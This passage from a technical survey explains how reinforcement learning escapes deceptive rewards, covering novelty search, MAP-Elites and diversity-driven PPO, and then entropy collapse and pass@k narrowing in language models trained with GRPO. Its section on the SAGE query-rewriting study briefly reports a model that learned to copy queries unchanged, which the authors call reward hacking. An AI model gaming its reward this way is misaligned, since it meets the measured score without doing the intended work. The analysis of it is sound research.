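The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because ES trained one policy and the other methods trained five. When some of the five got stuck in the enclosure, ending there stopped being novel, which pushed the other policies to go around it. Conti and colleagues think both the novelty score and the group helped, but they didn't test them separately.

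The Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, has a similar trap. ES learned to dive to the bottom, shoot fish and never come up, for a median score of 960. Surfacing means giving up points for a while, but a submarine with air can keep scoring. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs but reached only 1,044.5, because it had no incentive to shoot well. NSR-ES scored 2,329.7.

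NSRA-ES stayed at 960. In a run of 200 generations, $w$ can fall at most four times, to 0.8, so novelty never had much influence. Allowing $w$ to change every 10 generations raised its score to the level of NSR-ES. An adaptive weight removes the need to know in advance whether a task is deceptive, but someone still has to decide how long to wait before treating the algorithm as stuck.

### Comparing whole distributions of behaviour

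A policy with random actions can finish in a different place each time. Suppose one policy always stops at the middle of a wall, while another finishes 3 metres to the left half the time and 3 metres to the right the other half. Both have the same average final position, but the two policies never finish in the same place.

*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* therefore compares distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. For these two policies it is 3 metres. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing as two groups of points move apart, whereas a squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel levels off.

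The paper's method, behaviour-guided evolution strategies (BGES), gives each noisy copy of the policy the score

$$s_i = (1-\beta)(R_i - R) + \beta\,\text{WD}_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the copy's return, $R$ is the current policy's return, $\text{WD}_i$ is the Wasserstein distance from recent behaviour and $\beta$ is a weight. In the wall experiments, recent behaviour meant the previous two policies.

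Both experiments put a barrier between the agent and its goal and penalised the agent at each step for its distance from the goal, as in the wall example. One agent was a point that moved on a plane for 50 steps. The other was a four-legged robot with eight motor controls, which had 400 steps and first had to learn to walk. A return above −800 for the point, or above −5,000 for the robot, meant the agent had got round the wall. If the penalty equals the distance, these thresholds correspond to average distances of 16 and 12.5 units.

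Over five runs per task, BGES was the only method that reached the goal in both tasks. The others were plain ES, NSR-ES and a policy-gradient method that used NoisyNet. With the wall in place, plain ES didn't even learn to walk forwards. For BGES, the designers described the point's behaviour by its final position. They described the robot's by the reward still to come at each step of the episode, which they found necessary for learning to walk.

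### MAP-Elites: the best policy of every kind

Novelty search does not select for better versions of a behaviour it has already found. Quality-diversity methods search for a collection of policies that behave differently and each perform well. The best known is MAP-Elites, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as a repeated cycle. The algorithm first divides the space of behaviour descriptions into cells and fills some of them with random policies. It then picks a stored policy, changes it slightly, runs the new version and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The new policy is stored there if the cell is empty or if the new policy outscores the existing one.

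Suppose each cell is a square of floor around the wall. A robot that finishes near the end of the wall scores less than one that finishes in the dead end, but the two are in different cells, so they don't compete. MAP-Elites therefore keeps the first robot, and a small change to it may produce one that gets past the wall. Go-Explore's archive also keeps unpromising places, but it stores a route to each cell, whereas MAP-Elites stores a complete policy.

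Each extra number in the description multiplies the number of cells, as it does when counting visits, and here every cell can hold a whole neural network. Random changes to a large network also rarely produce anything useful, so the PGA-ME method makes half of its new policies by random changes and half by policy-gradient updates, which rely on a critic.

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, found that these updates helped little where they were most needed. PGA-ME did as well as their own method on ordinary walking tasks, but it failed when a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze and when a robot arm had to move a cube. They attribute these failures to a reward too sparse and deceptive to train an accurate critic. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain MAP-Elites, which has no critic, also scored close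 to zero on these tasks.

Their method first trains a network, without rewards, on recordings of varied behaviour. The network takes 50 extra numbers as input, and changing them changes what the robot does. MAP-Elites then searches over these 50 numbers instead of about 20,000 network weights. This worked on both hard tasks, and even 10,000 random choices of the numbers covered more behaviours than 10,000 random networks. Starting MAP-Elites from ordinary policies trained on the same recordings didn't work nearly as well, so the extra data alone don't explain the gain. But the method can't produce a behaviour that the pretrained network doesn't contain, so if no recording shows anything like a way round a wall, it may never find one.

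One additional test gives cleaner evidence about local optima. It compared two related optimisers searching the same 50 numbers, one that pursued only the reward and one that also kept an archive of different behaviours. The best policies from the optimiser with the archive earned more reward, so diversity helped it find better policies as well as a wider collection of behaviours.

### Diversity built into PPO

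PPO can also train a diverse group directly, without an archive. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an objective for $N$ policies with returns $f_i$ and behaviour descriptions $b_i$:

$$S = \sum_i f_i - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\; e^{-\|b_i-b_j\|^2/\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ sets how close two behaviours must be to count as similar. Two policies that both earn 10 in exactly the same way give $S = 20 - 10 = 10$, so the second adds nothing. Replacing it with one that earns only 1 but behaves very differently raises $S$ to 11.

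They prove that each policy can follow the gradient of $S$ with an ordinary policy-gradient update if its reward includes an extra term for moving away from similar, successful policies. The exact formula also multiplies the task reward by a weight that can become negative. For a policy that earns 1 and behaves almost exactly like one that earns 9, the weight is $1 - \tfrac12\sqrt{9/1} = -0.5$, so training would make the policy worse at the task. This made training collapse, so their algorithm, RePPO, fixes the weight at 1.

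On four simulated walking tasks, RePPO had the best combined score for quality and diversity, though an archive method matched it on one. Its most relevant result for deceptive rewards is on Seaquest. Eight PPO policies trained separately all patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five RePPO runs, the best policy worked just below the surface and outscored every separately trained policy. RePPO differed from the separate runs only in its push for diversity, so this comparison avoids the humanoid test's problem of unequal group sizes.

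A population that evolves without this push for novelty may still converge on one behaviour. In *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, Mustafaoglu, Pingali and Miikkulainen (2025) combine PPO with evolution because they think clipping keeps PPO too close to its current behaviour. Their method needed 26.8% less experience than PPO on the game Breakout. But it chooses parents by score alone, so when a wall blocks the way, all the parents could be agents stuck in the dead end. They tested it only on Breakout and Pong, so their results don't show whether it can escape a dead end.

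### Stepping stones, or a helpful description?

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that most ambitious objectives don't guide a search towards achieving them. The search has to pass through stepping stones, which are intermediate behaviours that may look nothing like success, and selecting for closeness to success can eliminate them.

*Abandoning Objectives* gives the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. When the robot first tries to step rhythmically, it usually falls, while lunging forwards may carry it further, so selection by distance favours the lunge. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright. Over 50 runs, robots evolved with novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected by distance. The best robot from novelty search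 walked 13.7 metres, and the best selected by distance walked 6.8 metres.

One objection to novelty search is that there are too many ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander outside and keep finishing in new places without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal solved it in 2. The objective still did no better, but novelty search had lost nearly all its advantage.

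A long behaviour description doesn't necessarily cause the same problem. In the enclosed maze, novelty search did about as well when the description recorded 200 positions along the route, or 400 numbers. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to NEAT, which starts with simple networks and so tends to find simple behaviours before chaotic ones. ES changes a network of fixed size and doesn't search from simple to complex, which may be why BGES failed to get the point round the wall when the description listed every state the point had passed through.

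Critics also argue that whoever chooses the description has already supplied much of the solution. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) notes that expert users choose the descriptions for MAP-Elites. A reviewer of Conti and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, warned that an overly varied description could send the search in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley's results in the hard maze show how much the choice can matter:

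| Behaviour description | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |
| Final position on a 4-by-4 grid | Still solved, but about three times as slowly |
| Final distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

The coarse grid keeps distant parts of the maze separate, whereas a robot in the dead end and one in the correct passage can be equally far from the goal. If novelty is measured by that distance, the second robot no longer counts as new once the archive contains the first.

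A robot's final position doesn't reveal where the goal is, and selection by closeness to the goal failed even though it used the goal's location. But choosing final position as the description of behaviour requires knowing that the task is about getting somewhere. RePPO's descriptions in Seaquest similarly record where the submarine spends its time, and the better strategy differed from the usual one in the submarine's depth. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the method diversifies only what the description measures.

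The Atari experiments by Conti and colleagues are a partial answer, because they described behaviour the same way in every game, using the full contents of the console's 128-byte memory at each step. This description wasn't adapted to Seaquest, yet agents trained with it still learned to bring the submarine to the surface. But on Montezuma's Revenge, all four versions of ES scored zero.

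## Language models: when reinforcement learning narrows the search for answers

A language model can also settle for a safe, mediocre option. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. The model's reward, from 0 to 1, is higher when a search program ranks the relevant documents higher for the rewritten query.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, the original wording scored 0.663, while the same model's rewrites before training scored 0.637. Rewriting a question therefore lowered the score on average, and models trained with earlier methods tended to copy the question instead. One such method finished at 0.668, only 0.005 above the original wording.

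Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. Earlier prompts included an instruction to keep the query if the model couldn't improve it, so they wrote a prompt that encourages the model to rewrite queries in different ways. They also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for every exact copy of the original query.

| Training | Score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 51% |
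| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95% |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The whole gain came from the new prompt. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies, but the score fell slightly, probably because some of the original queries were already the best.

Wang and colleagues call the copying both reward hacking and a deceptive local optimum. It is mainly a case of deceptive reward, because a model that copies does worse on the same score it is trained on. The reward itself may also have a small error. Many search programs were built using these same question sets and perform worse when the wording changes slightly, so the score may favour the original wording more than a human judge would. The penalty adds another error, because the model now gains by changing a perfect query as long as the change lowers the score by less than 0.02.

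### How PPO and GRPO train a language model

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and an episode is one complete answer. The model usually explores only by drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random these draws are.

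In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program compares mathematical results with a known answer and runs tests on code.

PPO works with language models much as it does in games. *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation* (2025) uses it to train a model to rewrite search queries. The search results determine the reward, and the objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

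GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, does without the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. As *DAPO* (2025) describes it, the advantage of answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the answer gets this same advantage. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time produces eight wrong answers in 92% of groups.

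### One try and many tries

To find out whether training has cost a model any of its rarer correct answers, researchers let it try each question many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct. For a question with success rate $p$ it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score for a test is the average over its questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and reduces the second to zero.

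| Tries | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good as the original with one try per question, but the original is better with eight or more tries because it still occasionally solves the hard question.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given few tries, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. The tests covered mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before reinforcement learning than after it, with 128 tries per question. During one training run, the share of training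 questions solved in a single try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell steadily. PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms gave similar results.

With hundreds of tries, a model might reach a correct number by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 hard school-level questions that it had answered correctly at least once. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses explain little of its success there. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself, but this test used only two problems.

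### How rare correct answers disappear

When all eight answers in a group are wrong, GRPO makes no update from that question, so the group doesn't directly make a rare correct answer any rarer. The correct answer becomes rarer through updates on other questions, because all questions share the network's parameters.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) measured this effect by counting the different final answers a model gave to each question. On questions it hadn't yet solved, a model in training gave fewer different answers than the original model did in the same number of attempts. Learning to answer easy questions consistently had also made its answers to hard ones less varied.

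*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that GRPO training on olympiad-style problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%. Overall pass@256 went from 69.1% to 68.3%, a change about as large as the variation between runs, but it fell by 39 points on problems that the original model solved between 0.2% and 10% of the time. Zhou counts about 654 lost problems in this group, but a separate table lists only about 201 across all difficulties. The two counts can't describe the same set of problems, so the percentages are a safer guide.

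Most of the harm seems to occur later in training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, its pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### Entropy collapse

The same narrowing appears in the model's entropy, which measures how random its choice of each token is. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven open models with three algorithms. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Entropy then drifted towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

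Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between a model's score $R$ and its entropy $H$ with the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

On this curve, a model can raise its score only by becoming less random, and the score cannot exceed $b-a$, its value at zero entropy. The paper attributes the fall in entropy to which tokens training reinforces. Reinforcing a high-advantage token lowers entropy if the token was already likely, because the update makes it likelier still, and raises entropy if the token was unlikely. The first case was more common throughout training.

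The curve describes these runs, but it doesn't prove that low entropy limits a model's performance. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the original model's. Given many tries per problem, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the original, so lost randomness explains only part of the narrowing. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

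### Can training find new solutions?

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Several later results suggest that this isn't always true.

Yuan and colleagues followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the apparent discoveries may be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that training can make new problems solvable. When they trained only on questions with no correct answer among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. Each wrong answer received a reward of −1, without GRPO's comparison within the group, so training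 made those answers less likely and others more likely.

Longer training may also help. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged training with their method, ProRL, expands the set of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the original model. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) notes that their training covered diverse domains, so task variety may matter as well as training length.

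The clearest counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 tries, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. The starting model solved only one of the 11 problems that the trained model failed. The gap between the models was still narrowing as the number of tries grew, but the trained model had solved about thirty problems that the starting model had not.

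*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports a milder version of this result in a small model, whose pass@256 on school-level problems rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before training. The initial 94.5% supports that for most of the problems, but the model could solve more of them within 256 attempts after training, which is the opposite of narrowing.

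Outside help widens the search more reliably. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than the original model at every number of tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. The teacher's guidance plays the same role as a demonstration that leads an agent into the treasure passage.

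### How far the comparison with mazes goes

Like an agent in a maze, a language model learns only from what it tries, so a good approach that it rarely takes has little influence on its training. But the agent may never find the treasure, while a pretrained model starts with a great deal of useful behaviour, often including a small chance of giving the right answer. Training has to avoid losing that chance.

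Most mathematics questions offer no deceptive reward, because every wrong answer earns zero. A hard question taken alone therefore has a sparse reward. Across the whole training set, however, easy questions can act as a deceptive reward, since they provide quick rewards and learning them can erase rare solutions to other questions. Partial credit is closer to a true deceptive reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward for the share of tests a program passes with a reward for passing all of them. Partial credit sped up early learning and ended with a slightly higher pass@1, but with lower scores when the model had more tries. The two rewards led to success on nearly the same training tasks, so partial credit was at most a weak trap.

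A fall in pass@256 isn't always a failure. RLVR rewards success in one try, and a model that gives the same correct answer every time is ideal by that standard. The model in the two-question example is trapped because it scores 45% in one try and would score far higher if it solved both questions.

Text also has no simple map. Two answers that differ by one word are different texts, so nearly every answer is new and counting exact texts says little. Researchers use several substitutes:

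| In a maze | For a language model | What the substitute can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to each square | How often the model has given each final answer | Different reasoning behind the same answer |
| Coverage | pass@k with many tries | Solutions too rare to appear in $k$ tries |
| Spread of visits | Number of different answers in one batch | Whether the answers are new or repeated from earlier batches |
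| Randomness of moves | Entropy of the next token | Whether a change of wording changes the argument |

Returning to a remembered state is easier in text than in a maze, because a program can save a partial answer and continue from it later. Outside a simulator, this return step is the hard part of Go-Explore.

### Raising the clipping limit and controlling entropy

PPO clips relative changes in an action's probability, so a common action can gain more probability per update than a rare one. GRPO inherits this. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on the change from 20% to 28%, which kept entropy higher. It leaves the lower limit at 20% because loosening it could drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed the direction of both effects by removing one limit at a time. Entropy rose without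 the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

*DAPO* added a series of changes to GRPO one at a time and tested a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The higher limit raised the score modestly, from 36% to 38%, while the whole series raised it from 30% to 50%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, since GRPO learns nothing from them.

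An entropy bonus is the traditional remedy, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that its results on language models depend heavily on the weight. Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens that reduce entropy most, those that combine a high probability with a high advantage. Their Clip-Cov method blocks the update for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to running these methods, lists average scores over seven mathematics tests:

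| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The newer comparison in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found no such stable order. Clip-Cov had the best average over five tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, and KL-Cov had the best average with a 7-billion-parameter model. *DAPO* was best on one test when the larger model gave its single most likely answer. The methods that preserved the most entropy weren't consistently the most accurate.

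The run that trained the larger model with Clip-Cov also failed completely. The model solved 60.8% of the problems on one test after 3,600 steps but 0.2% after 4,000, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required form. Nearly every group then contained only wrong answers, so the model had no signal that could correct it.

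### Counting answers

Song and colleagues applied the count bonus from mazes to language models by counting final answers instead of texts. Even after many samples, their models had given fewer than 50 different answers to a question on average, so the counts are easy to keep. The bonus is still $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question.

The model could collect this bonus by ending the same reasoning with a new number, so the bonus trains only the reasoning, not the final answer.

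The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their test scores. Revisiting a square in a maze may reveal something beyond it, but a wrong answer to a mathematics question stays wrong. Song and colleagues suspect that rewarding the model for repeating a wrong answer harms what it learns, so they subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that. This version beat GRPO on nearly all their tests.

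The bonus still doesn't guarantee variety within a batch, because a model could earn it by giving the same rare answer eight times. Another version penalises each answer for every duplicate in the current batch. On unsolved questions, it produced 5.4 different answers per batch of eight, compared with 4.8 for GRPO. It solved fewer questions during training than the version with the constant, but its answers were more varied at the end.

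Counting final answers works only when few distinct answers are possible. Nearly every proof or long program would be different, so each would earn the full bonus.

### Training for many tries

A more direct remedy is to reward the model for success in $k$ tries. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formulas for one such method. For a group of $N$ answers, of which $N_{\text{neg}}$ are wrong, the average reward is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the group include a correct one:

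$$\bar R = 1 - \binom{N_{\text{neg}}}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

A correct answer then has the advantage $(1-\bar R)/\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$, and the wrong answers have negative advantages that balance it. For groups of eight and $k = 4$, the advantages are:

| Correct answers in the group | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | pass@4: correct | pass@4: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
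| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |

If five of the eight answers are correct, any four must include a correct one, so the method stops training on that question, whereas GRPO would continue to make the model more consistent on it. The method still learns nothing when all eight answers are wrong, however, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have seen pass@1 fall under this kind of training, which is a drawback for a model whose users see only one answer.

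### Choosing which questions to train on

Yuan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), also gives less weight to questions the model can already solve. It weights each question by how much a higher success rate would still improve pass@16. With eight samples per question, a question with no correct answers gets a weight of 6, one with a single correct answer gets 2.1, and one with four or more gets zero.

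Of the 30 questions on AIME 2025, the original model solved 16 within 256 tries, the GRPO model 14 and the BBG model 19. BBG's pass@1 was lower than GRPO's, at 9.9% against 10.8%. On two larger tests, BBG kept pass@256 near the original model's level while raising pass@1 by 8.6 and 12.7 points. BBG also gives less weight to correct answers than to wrong ones, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gain.

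Zhou's method, per-problem base anchoring (PBA), treats the hardest questions in nearly the opposite way. It first samples eight answers from the original model. If at least one is correct, GRPO trains on the question as usual. If none is, the method ignores the reward and keeps the model's behaviour on that question close to the original. Zhou compared this with simpler remedies, using one run of each:

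| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, stopped after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO with a penalty for leaving the original model | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with PBA | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Stopping early did not reduce one-try accuracy, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that late training mostly narrows the model. PBA beat GRPO on both measures in all three repeated runs. It preserves solutions the original model could already find, but it found essentially no new ones for problems that model couldn't solve. BBG pushes the model to search for solutions to those problems by making its wrong answers less likely. PBA and BBG were tested on different models and training problems, so their scores don't show which one handles the hardest questions better.
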